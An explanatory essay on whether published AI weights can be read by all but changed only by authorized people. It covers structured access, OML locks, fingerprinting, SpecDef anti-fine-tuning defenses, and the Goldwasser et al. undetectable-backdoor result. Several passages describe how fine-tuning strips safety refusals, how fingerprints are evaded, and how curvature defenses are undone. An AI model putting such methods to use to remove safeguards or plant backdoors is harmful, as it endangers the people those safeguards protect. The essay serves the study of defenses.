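# Publishing AI models while restricting who may change them: access control and trustworthiness

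## What gets published and what a ban on changes can cover

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets most of its behavior from training on examples. Training produces a large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model. Others put the file online for anyone to download. More than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were released this way, according to *AI openness*, an article published that year by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization.

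Publishing a model lets outsiders study it, test it and adapt it to their needs, but it also lets them remove the developer's safeguards against harmful use. Some proposals for trustworthy AI try to keep the benefit and avoid the danger by letting everyone read the system's code and weights but allowing only authorized people to change them. Whether this can work depends on what the developer publishes and which copies the ban on changes must cover.

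### Weights and fine-tuning

Engineers call the numbers weights. A chatbot turns the user's text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. One unit in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, roughly

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is one more learned number and f is a fixed function. Before training, the weights are random and the output is nonsense. During training, a computer compares the output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over what may be trillions of fragments of text. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can read rules off them the way a programmer reads code.

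Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that loading them at their original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory, and that the processors to run the model cost about $300,000. Smaller models run on a personal computer.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little more on new examples, which changes its weights again. This matters once weights are public, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, because customizing a model usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language, but it can also remove safeguards, such as trained refusals to give harmful help.

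People also round weights off so that the model fits on a smaller machine, delete weights that contribute little, or merge several models into one. Much of this is routine and harmless, but a ban on all changes to downloaded copies would forbid it along with the removal of safeguards. Anyone who proposes such a ban therefore has to decide which changes they object to.

### The parts of a release

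Ordinary software consists almost entirely of source code, but an AI system has several parts, and a developer can publish or withhold each one. The G7 digital ministers (2026), who agreed in Paris on a shared vocabulary for open AI, list the weights, the training code, the training data and the code for running the model, along with any restrictions on use. A public chatbot usually also has a system prompt.

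Training code is the software that prepares the data and runs the training. It shows what the developer filtered out, which settings the developer chose and how error was measured, but it doesn't include the data itself. The training data shows whose language and records the model learned from, and readers can search it for the origin of a bias. Developers often cannot lawfully share this data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical data as an example. The Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, accepts a description in place of such data if it is detailed enough for a hospital to build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Full publication does happen. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released weights and code under a permissive license and used only public datasets,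 though readers must fetch some of them from the original providers.

Anyone with the weights can run the model on any input, as often as they like and without being monitored, and can inspect its internal activity while it runs. The weights don't record how they were produced. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that someone who has only the weights, only the code or only the data cannot rebuild the model or check that the weights came from the training the developer describes.

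The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a similar early technique, in which a company could restrict OpenAI's GPT-3 to mathematics by putting a few sample exchanges before each question, including a polite refusal to discuss a presidential election. Anyone who reads the prompt can see what the operator asked for, which can't be learned from the weights.

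Serving code receives the request, runs the weights and returns the answer. It may also contain filters that block certain requests or replies. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide these filters, which gives outsiders a skewed idea of how the model itself performs. Withholding the serving code protects little. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code for producing text, because its replies were often offensive. Shevlane recounts that users could find substitutes for that code online.

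### The official copy and the downloaded copy

Open source projects have long let anyone read their code while letting only a few people change the official copy, meaning the version that the developer or responsible body maintains, signs or runs. For example, anyone may download the code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but only its maintainers can write to the official copy. Outsiders send them proposed changes for review. This restriction works because the official copy sits on machines the maintainers control. It does not stop people from changing the copies they have downloaded.

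An AI developer can guard its official copy in the same way. A ban on changes can also target downloaded copies, but the developer lacks its usual means of control over those. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards, and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and whoever holds the copy can alter it and pass it on without the developer knowing. The developer also can't recall the files. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party is in charge.

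The body responsible for the official copy decides who may write to it, has a second person check each change, and can sign the approved version so that others recognize it. For downloaded copies, the developer can forbid certain changes in the legal terms and take violators to court. Developers can also build technical measures into the weights. Some aim to make fine-tuning fail, while the design in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) aims to keep some abilities out of reach of anyone without a secret key.

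A developer could use permissions to prevent changes to its official copy of a model, but not to downloaded copies, because whoever holds a downloaded copy sets the permissions on the machine where it is stored.

### Why a ban on modification is not open source

A release that forbids people to modify their own copies is not open source, even if they can read all of it. The third clause of the Open Source Definition requires a license to allow modifications and derived works. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that "the mere ability to read source isn't enough" for independent review and rapid improvement, since people also need to experiment and share the results. The Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition applies the same rule to AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the freedom to modify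 expressly includes changing the system's output. Prohibiting the removal of safeguards is therefore enough to disqualify a release.

The fourth clause of the older definition does allow a license to require that altered versions carry a different name or version number, because users have a right to know who is responsible for the software they run. An open source license can therefore protect an official copy by letting other people change their own copies but not pass the result off as the original.

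Critics of the AI definition want more openness, and neither they nor the Open Source Initiative proposes to give up the freedom to modify. The security technologist Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that the definition lets developers keep training data secret, when the data is in effect the source code. The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data, and that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

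### From fully open to access through a service

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged ways to release a model in six steps: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. The G7 ministers divide the downloadable end more finely, by license and by what comes with the weights. The two schemes combine as follows, omitting staged release because it is a matter of timing.

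| Form of release | What outsiders receive | Can they alter a copy? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source with open data | Weights, all code, all training data | Yes, and they may | Apertus 1.5 |
| Open source | The same, with a description of any data that the developer cannot share | Yes, and they may | A medical model trained on private records |
| Open weights | Weights and the code to run them, under an open source license | Yes, and they may | OpenAI's GPT-OSS |
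| Weights available | The same, under a license with restrictions | Yes, but the license may forbid it | Meta's Llama models |
| Access through a service | Answers, and sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's terms | No, they have no copy | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | No | DeepMind's Gopher, when announced |

Both "open weights" and "weights available" models are open-weight in the usual broad sense that anyone can download the weights. A license that banned modification would put a model in the "weights available" row, since the G7 text counts permission to modify as part of any open source license. In every row, outsiders who receive the weights are able to alter them, and only their legal right to do so varies. No row covers a model that anyone can read in full but only authorized people can alter.

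One compromise is to give the weights only to people the developer has vetted. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends this for models that pass defined safety thresholds and still offer clear scientific benefit, following the example of UK Biobank, which opens its medical data to trusted researchers. Solaiman considers such vetting a real but unreliable barrier, because recipients can share the files.

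### Structured access

The idea of letting people use a model while controlling whether they can modify or reproduce it goes back to Shevlane, who called it structured access. OpenAI was already doing something similar with GPT-3, which approved customers could use only through OpenAI's servers.

Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls depend on the other two, because users who can retrain the model or build their own version of it can remove a rule built into the original.

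A model file is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool for certain purposes without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. Shevlane argues that sharing the information selectively works badly because no amount of it enables only the good uses. Anyone who knows enough to use the technology can use it as they please. The developer also cannot take the information back later or stop recipients from spreading it.

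Keeping the model on a server is therefore preferred. Shevlane reviews methods for protecting a model that runs on the user's own hardware, including encrypted weights and networks that break when someone fine-tunes them, and calls this "an uphill struggle". On a server, the developer can allow some modification by vetting customers' proposed changes before they take effect. Outside researchers could send in their analysis tools and get the results back.

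This solves the problem of modification by keeping the weights from the public, which gives up part of what the read-but-not-write proposals want. It also leaves one party in charge. Shevlane answers that objection with a distinction between freedom and power, taken from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Open weights give each user the freedom to do as they like with the model, but no power over what anyone else does with it. Sharing that power would require governments or independent bodies to help decide who gets access to what. The worry about who is in charge also applies to any scheme that lets only a short list of people make changes, because somebody has to draw up the list.

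### A city's benefit model

Suppose a city publishes the model that scores welfare applications to show its staff which ones to check first. Two real cases are similar. The French family-benefits agency, Cnaf, has published the source code of the model it has used since January 2026 to help select files for checks. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) complained that the agency was meanwhile defending in court the secrecy of the disputed version. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check and in 2023 gave its code and documentation to journalists who asked for them (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

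Anyone could read Amsterdam's model and learn that it computes a score from 15 features, and that an application scoring above 0.56 goes on to further investigation. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page lists income, assets, housing and earlier benefits among the data. Readers would not see the records of past applicants, which privacy law protects. The journalists found they could not verify the city's analysis without such data, so the city ran their tests itself and sent back totals, which the journalists had to take partly on trust.

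Anyone could also copy the model and alter the copy, for example by raising the threshold to 0.7, dropping a feature, or retraining it on invented applicants. This would not affect anyone's benefits, because the benefits office does not run that copy, but it could mislead people if someone presented the altered copy as the city's. A ban on changes would not stop applicants seeking an advantage from entering their own details into an unaltered copy to see which answers lower the score.

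Only the city's authorized staff, or an intruder who had obtained their access, could alter the model in use. In tests, the first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and city staff retrained it after giving some past cases more weight and others less. That removed most of the gap in the test data. In the live pilot, however, Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men to be. The city shelved the project in November 2023. A rule about who may change the model would not have prevented any of this, because authorized staff made the changes.

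A ban on changes to the official copy also has to cover the serving code and its settings, because locking the weights would not protect the threshold. The threshold is a setting applied to the finished score, and someone able to edit it could send many more applicants to investigators without changing any weights. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the pilot flagged too many people because the city had set the threshold too low.

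For the city, the official copy is still nearly all that matters, because a score has consequences only when the benefits office acts on it. However, if someone removes the safeguards from a general-purpose language model and uses it to write malicious code, the model works just as well on their own computer as on the developer's, and the developer's permissions have no effect there.

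## Can a downloaded model be locked against changes? The theory

The simplest lock is a wrapper, a small program that runs the model only if the user has permission. The user sends the developer a short code computed from the question, and the developer sends back a token. The token is a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. With x for the question, p for the token and M for the model,

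locked model(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature for x, and nothing otherwise

In practice nobody can forge the signature, but the owner of the computer can bypass the check. It is a single branch in the program, and the weights come in the same download, so the owner can delete the branch or load the weights into a program without it. Signing the weights file has the same weakness, because a signature can't prevent a computer from running an altered copy.

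In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) started from this wrapper's failure and tried to define a lock that would hold even when the attacker owns the hardware.

### What a real lock would have to do

OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone should be able to download the model and run it locally, while the developer is paid for each use and can enforce rules before the model answers. Several of OML's authors work at the Sentient Foundation, which is building a platform for such models. The lock restricts use, but it also affects who can change the model, because anyone who extracts a working copy without the permission check can fine-tune it freely.

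Formally, the developer converts M into a locked model that takes a question and a token. With the right token, the locked model's answer must stay within a small distance ε_utility of M's answer. With any other token, it must differ from M's answer by more than ε_robust, which is larger than ε_utility. The check must slow the model only slightly and extend throughout the computation, so that removing it ruins the model.

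Cheng and colleagues state the two security requirements as games. The attacker holds the entire locked model, can inspect and alter it at will, and may obtain N authorized answers.

- **Extraction resistance.** The attacker builds a separate model that needs no tokens. A referee then draws a new question, and the attacker wins if the separate model answers it within ε_utility of the original.
- **Forgery resistance.** The attacker sees a new question and wins by producing a token that gets a proper answer out of the locked model.

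A scheme is secure if no attacker with a given amount of time and a given N can win either game with more than a small stated probability.

Cheng and colleagues use "open-access" in a limited sense, comparing their ideal to compiled software, which people can run without seeing how it works. Every method in their survey that blocks unauthorized use also hides the original weights. This is hard to avoid, because outsiders who can read the weights and code well enough to reproduce the calculation can do so in a program without the lock. A proposal that lets everyone read the model therefore can't rely on this kind of lock.

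### Copying a model from its answers

Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme, even one that hides the weights perfectly, is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers. If the number of possible questions is finite, the attacker can ask them all and store the answers. For example, a model that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰ possible questions, so a table with about a million rows can replace it. If the number is infinite, the attacker can ask random questions and fit a new model of the same design to the answers. The new model's average error shrinks toward zero as the number of answers grows.

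This attacker never looks inside the locked model, so the proof also applies to a model on the developer's own server. The proof rules out absolute protection, but not protection that would take too many resources to break.

Another of their theorems estimates how many answers a copy takes. An attacker succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of answers N satisfies

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

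Here ε is the average squared error the attacker will tolerate, on outputs scaled from 0 to 1, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and C is a constant. The pseudo-dimension d measures how flexible the model's design is. It is roughly the largest number of inputs on which models of that design can produce every pattern of high and low outputs.

If C = 1, d = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, then log(1/δ) is about 4.6 and N is 1,000,004.6 / 0.01, or about 10⁸ answers. The total depends almost entirely on d and ε. Reducing δ, the chance of failure, from 0.01 to one in a million adds fewer than a thousand answers, while reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies the total by a hundred. The smaller ε is more realistic, since a squared error of 0.1 means that the copy is typically off by about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

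Simple models need far fewer answers. A linear score over 15 features, the number Amsterdam's welfare model used, has d = 16, so it needs about 2,060 answers under the same settings.

A developer could use this to set prices, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, because making a copy costs at least the price per answer times the number of answers, plus the cost of training. At one cent each, 10⁸ answers cost a million dollars. But nobody knows the value of C. The proof shows only that such a constant exists, and if it were 0.01, the bill would be $10,000. The formula shows how the number of answers grows, but that isn't enough to set a safe limit.

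The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows a family of designs that includes the model, draws questions at random and finds the best possible fit, however long the computation takes. It shows that this attacker succeeds with enough answers, but a developer who allows fewer may still be vulnerable, because a cleverer attacker might choose better questions or learn something from the locked file. For models that only sort inputs into two classes, Cheng and colleagues cite a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². With the same numbers and constant, that bound gives about 23 million answers.

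### Hiding the check inside the model

To stop people from cutting out the permission check, a developer would have to scramble the program so that nobody could find the check. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. The strongest form would reveal nothing about a program except its outputs. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts that the work that formalized this goal also proved it impossible to achieve in general, and proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation.

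The weaker goal is that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can tell which one it was. With unlimited time, this is easy to achieve by listing every program of that size that computes the same function and publishing the first in alphabetical order. Both originals lead to the same published program, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. For any program of interest the list is far too long to go through, so the difficulty is getting the same effect quickly.

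Cheng and colleagues show how obfuscation would make a lock possible. The developer would set the wrapper to return noise when the token is invalid, obfuscate the whole program and publish the result. Obfuscation doesn't change the program's behavior, so an attacker who gets a proper answer with a token they made themselves must have forged a signature, which cryptographers have good reason to think is infeasible.

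Their argument against extraction is weaker. They compare the plain wrapper with another program that computes the same thing but interweaves the check with the model. The two look alike after obfuscation, so a method for removing the check from one would also work on the other. This is a contradiction only if the check is hard to remove from the second program, which they assume but don't prove. Indistinguishability obfuscation does guarantee that the published program is about as hard to unlock as the hardest equivalent program of the same size, so it provides a good lock if one of that size exists.

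Nobody can apply it to a large model. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed the first construction based on assumptions "that make real-world sense", but put the running time of fairly simple calculations at several days. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) made one major step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster by their own estimate, using a new and less tested hardness assumption. Their June 2026 revision still calls the technique "far from practical". By their figures, the improved step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time. If that step took one nanosecond, the whole computation would take more than two million times the age of the universe.

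The near-term targets are correspondingly small. *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation team PSE, aims to obfuscate programs with 64 bits of input, which it describes as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table. Sixty-four bits hold eight characters of plain text, while a language model processes thousands of characters at a time and performs billions of multiplications for each fragment of a word.

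No known result shows that obfuscation must have this much overhead, so a method with little overhead could still be found. Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that an efficient scheme must add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates, under the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. For a circuit of a trillion gates, that is about 2.5 percent, give or take a constant factor.

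Today's substitutes either lack the guarantee or run slowly. Ordinary software obfuscation renames, reorders and pads the code. It slows the program only a little, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break it eventually. Adding random numbers to the weights hides them well, but according to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), undoing this takes the secure chip as much work as the calculation it was supposed to hand off.

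Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted weights that it can't read. The user runs the model locally, and the developer decrypts the result if the user has permission. This is provably secure, but Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so a one-second answer would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The user also needs the developer to decrypt every answer, which removes much of the point of downloading the model.

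### Fingerprints: detection after the fact

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, can detect unauthorized use but doesn't block anything. It relies on fingerprints, which are secret pairs of a question and an unusual answer. The developer fine-tunes the model to give those answers and then releases the weights. A company that wants to host the model signs a license, puts down a deposit and agrees to request permission for every query. Inspectors pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the unusual answer comes back and the platform has no record of a permission request, the company loses its deposit.

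If a host skips permission for a fraction α of its queries, its chance of passing n independent checks is (1 − α)ⁿ. With 1,024 fingerprints to check, a host that cheats on 1 percent of queries has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of going undetected. Cheng and colleagues embedded 1,024 fingerprints in Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, while keeping its accuracy close to the original. After they fine-tuned it on 50,000 ordinary instructions, 712 of the fingerprints still worked, which raises the host's chance of going undetected to about 1 in 1,300. That is still a strong deterrent if the host isn't trying to remove the fingerprints.

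Hosts who try to evade fingerprinting have the advantage so far. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), several of whom also wrote the OML paper, completely evaded ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. The number of fingerprints matters so much because a host who learns that an ordinary fingerprint's question was a test can block it from then on.

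*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) proposes using the same scheme to discourage harmful retraining. In its example, a community builds a model committed to free speech, and a host retrains it to refuse political questions and offers it as a public chatbot. Inspectors recognize the fingerprints and confirm that the model's values have changed, and the host forfeits its deposit. The paper calls this "semi-open" access because hosts must sign and pay before they receive the weights. It leaves prevention to a future OML 2.0, which would run only on prompts that the community has signed.

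Someone who got the files from a third party and signed nothing has no deposit to lose. Inspectors also cannot query a model that someone runs privately on their own computer. Preventing the removal of safeguards depends on loyalty, the property that would stop a model from breaking the developer's rules. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that OML 1.0 achieves openness and payment but not loyalty.

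### Making retraining slow

A developer can also leave the weights readable and try to make fine-tuning too slow to be worthwhile. This is closer to the goal of the read-but-not-write proposals, because readers keep full access to the weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out the limits of this approach in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*.

Fine-tuning reduces the model's error, which engineers call the loss. The loss is like height in a landscape where each position is one setting of the weights. At each step, the trainer moves the weights downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. Long steps are safe where the ground curves gently, but in a narrow, steep-sided valley a long step lands high on the opposite wall, so the trainer must take more, shorter steps.

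The constant L is a ceiling on the curvature, meaning on how fast the slope can change from place to place. The standard step size is 1/L. For ordinary gradient descent, the method just described, Rosati and colleagues give the number of steps k as

k ≥ (L · D)² / ε²

where D is the distance from the starting weights to a point where the ground is level, and ε is how close to level the trainer wants to get. Doubling L multiplies the number by four, so 100 steps become 400. The fastest method that uses only slopes does better if the landscape is shaped like a bowl. Its formula is

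k ≥ √(2L · D² / ε) − 1

with ε now standing for the loss still to be removed. Doubling L then multiplies the steps by only about 1.41, and 100 become roughly 141. To slow training a thousandfold, a defender would have to raise the curvature about 32 times by the first formula and a million times by the second. Both formulas give the number of steps that guarantees success in the worst case, and an easy task may take fewer.

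Increasing D instead looks unpromising, because a trained model already lies close to the weights that most new tasks need, and Rosati and colleagues report that attempts to push it further away have failed. Trapping the trainer in a valley with no way down looks no better, because such valleys are rare in large networks and very hard to find, so curvature is the defender's remaining option.

A developer can raise the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose a tiny model computes a · b · x, with a and b both equal to 1. Setting a to 1,000 and b to 0.001 gives the same output for every x. But a small change to b now moves the output a thousand times as far, and the curvature of the squared error with respect to b is a million times greater. Training with a step size that used to work now overshoots badly.

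Rosati and colleagues do this to whole layers with a method called SpecDef. It multiplies a layer's largest singular values, the factors by which the layer stretches its input, and adds another layer that cancels the effect. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b takes under 15 seconds. When the multiplier was large enough, ordinary fine-tuning broke the models instead of teaching them the harmful task. Harmless fine-tuning also breaks them, since SpecDef blocks training on any subject.

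### The cost of undoing it

The protection works only against people who don't know about it or don't try to get around it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can restore fast training using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model. If M is the largest stretching factor in the protected model, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times larger.

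With M at a million, doubling the model's size brings the factor down to 1,000, and tripling it brings it down to 100. If the defender squares M to a trillion, the attacker can get back to 100 with a model six times the original size. The defender therefore has to square M just to double the model size the attacker needs. This is a worse trade than encryption offers, where each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it.

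In tests on a model with 360 million weights and every layer protected, a multiplier of 100,000 meant that restoring training took about four times as many weights as the protected model had. With a multiplier of 10 million, it took about ten times as many, and each training step lasted 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might discourage a hobbyist working with a very large model, but it wouldn't stop a company or a government.

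The result covers more than SpecDef. Under mild assumptions about the inputs and the other parts of the network, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so every defense that raises it without limit while preserving the model's behavior is open to the same attack. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any defense that works by prolonging harmful training. This broader claim is less secure because it depends on their case against distance and dead-end valleys, which they support with earlier findings rather than their own proof. It also concerns only the speed of training. If a developer kept dangerous material out of the training data from the start, an attacker who restored fast training would still have to find that material and teach it to the model.

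Slowing down training may still be worth doing where there is no attacker. People sometimes remove a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and a model that resists retraining would protect them from that. Rosati and colleagues recommend slowing down training for this purpose but advise against relying on it for security.

Their analysis leaves out attackers who can afford to train a new model, either from scratch or on the protected model's answers. It also doesn't address harmful prompts, which require no change to the weights. For real security they point to methods that don't depend on training speed, such as secure hardware that attests to the software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets a user decrypt only the result of a particular computation. Functional encryption would hide the weights from readers as well as from attackers.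 According to Cheng and colleagues, it works so far only for a very small set of functions.

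## What reading the code and weights can prove

A developer who can't prevent changes to downloaded copies can still publish everything and control who changes the official copy. The main reason to publish everything is that outsiders who read the system may find its faults and confirm that nothing is hidden in it.

### Open designs and many readers

The oldest argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security should depend only on the key, a short secret that users can replace if it leaks. A design is harder to keep secret than a key because every user's equipment contains it. It is also much harder to replace.

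The official copy of an AI system fits this principle well. The developer can publish the code and weights and keep secret only the signing key and the passwords of the people who may make changes. A model that selects people for checks fits it less well. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the US tax authority, which may look for signs in tax returns that often go with evasion. Tax cheats who learned the signs would change their returns, and the signs would stop working. The rule itself therefore has to stay secret, and hiding a key instead would not protect it.

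Programmers' second argument for publishing code is that the more people read it, the sooner one of them notices a mistake. The open source advocate Eric Raymond summed this up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Opponents answer that attackers can read the code too.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

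The argument begins with how fast testing removes bugs. Each bug has a rate ε, the chance that an hour of testing reveals it. A bug with a rate of 1/10 takes about ten hours to find. The chance that a bug is still there after t hours is e^(−εt), and while it remains, it causes failures at the rate ε. On average, it therefore adds ε · e^(−εt) to the system's failure rate.

The total depends on how many bugs the program has at each rate. Using an argument from statistical physics, Anderson derives a density of about K/ε, where K reflects the quality of the original code. This means that a program has as many bugs that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as bugs that take 10 to 100 hours. Adding up all the bugs gives

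failure rate = ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K · ∫ e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t

If K = 10, the system fails about once every 100 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and about once every 1,000 hours after 10,000 hours. The average time between failures grows only in proportion to the time spent testing. Safety engineers likewise find that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run 100,000 hours between failures.

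Suppose that withholding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson's later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. The table uses λ = 5, K = 10 and 10,000 hours of testing.

| Can testers read the source? | Can attackers read it? | Hours an attacker needs to find a hole |
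|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
| No | No | 1,000 |
| Yes | No | 5,000 |
| No | Yes | 200 |

When nobody can read the source, 10,000 hours of testing are only as effective as 2,000 hours with the source. After that testing, an attacker with the source would need 2,000/10 = 200 hours to find a hole. An attacker without it would take five times as long, or 1,000 hours, the same as when both testers and attackers can read the source.

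A company that tests its own closed software seems to get the 5,000 hours in the third row. Anderson replies that this advantage soon disappears, because outsiders do most of the testing on a large product. Even if source access made 30 employees a hundred times as effective, they would match only 3,000 outside testers, and a large product may have tens of thousands. The fourth row applies to a developer whose secret code leaks after closed testing.

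### What breaks the symmetry

The result holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent, people find them at random, and the developer fixes each one immediately without creating new ones. Anderson wanted to draw attention to the cases where these conditions fail.

Developers often don't fix bugs immediately. IBM used to fix faults in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's group dealt with security vendors who did nothing until television coverage forced them to, and with one that spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame. Openness helps because the prospect of publication puts pressure on the vendor. The problem is worse for downloaded models, because someone who reads the weights and finds a way around the safeguards can use it on every copy already downloaded, however quickly the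 developer repairs the official one.

Attackers also need only one bug. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but has only a 0.1 percent chance of finding the one the attacker found. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla, who concluded from this that publishing and fixing bugs may do more harm than good, since it hardly strengthens the patched systems and makes the unpatched ones easy targets.

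The number of possible readers matters less than what they read. Volunteers tend to fix the faults that annoy them, while a hostile government can pay people to study a dull component that nobody else looks at. Bugs may also be related, so that finding one leads to others. For about 20 years, banks relied on obscure processors to protect cash card PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in 2000, many more followed, and the processors soon offered little protection.

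Other effects favor openness. Programmers who expect others to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Around 2005, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. Anderson infers that better code or more effective testing compensated for Linux's smaller number of users.

The assumption that repairs create no new faults is especially doubtful for AI models. When Amsterdam retrained its welfare model to remove one bias, the model showed a bias in the opposite direction in the live pilot.

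### Clean source code, compromised program

Reading source code is useful only if the computer runs the program that the code describes. A program called a compiler translates source code into the instructions that the computer carries out. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler can add instructions that appear in no source code.

The trick is possible because the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version builds the next. Thompson began with the harmless example of adding a symbol for the vertical tab. A programmer first defines the symbol in the compiler's source using the character's number, 11, and builds the compiler. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the newly built compiler can translate it. Every later version still translates the symbol to 11, even though the number no longer appears in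 the source.

Thompson used the same method for an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler translated its own source. He built this compiler once and deleted the changes from the source. Anyone who then used it to compile the clean source would get another compromised compiler, and Thompson could still log in. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

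Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered with a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Use the unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler from its published source. The result contains different machine instructions from the suspect, but it should translate programs in exactly the same way.
2. Use this result to build the same source again.
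3. Compare the new program with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is honest and was its own builder, the two should match bit for bit.

To pass the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways. A match means that people who read the source are reading what the machine runs, but it doesn't show that the source is harmless. Wheeler proved the method formally and demonstrated it on three compilers, including the widely used GCC.

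Gadi Evron (2009) objected on a security mailing list that the problem extends beyond the compiler, and that at some point people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can be stretched to cover other components. Thompson had already warned that an attacker could hide the same trick in a processor's built-in code, where it would be almost impossible to find.

### Why weights are harder to check

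For a neural network, training takes the place of compiling. The closest equivalent of Wheeler's test would be to train the model again from the published code and data and compare the weights. This requires all the data, the same random starting weights, and enough money for the training.

Readers who know that a compiler matches its source can read the source to learn what the compiler does. Knowing that a model's weights perfectly match its training code is less useful, because the code doesn't contain the rule that the model learned. Readers can find that rule in the weights only if the model is very simple, such as a weighted sum of 15 features.

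*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no feasible inspection can rule out a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that appears only with a secret trigger. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. It can then sell this service to applicants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the firm's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

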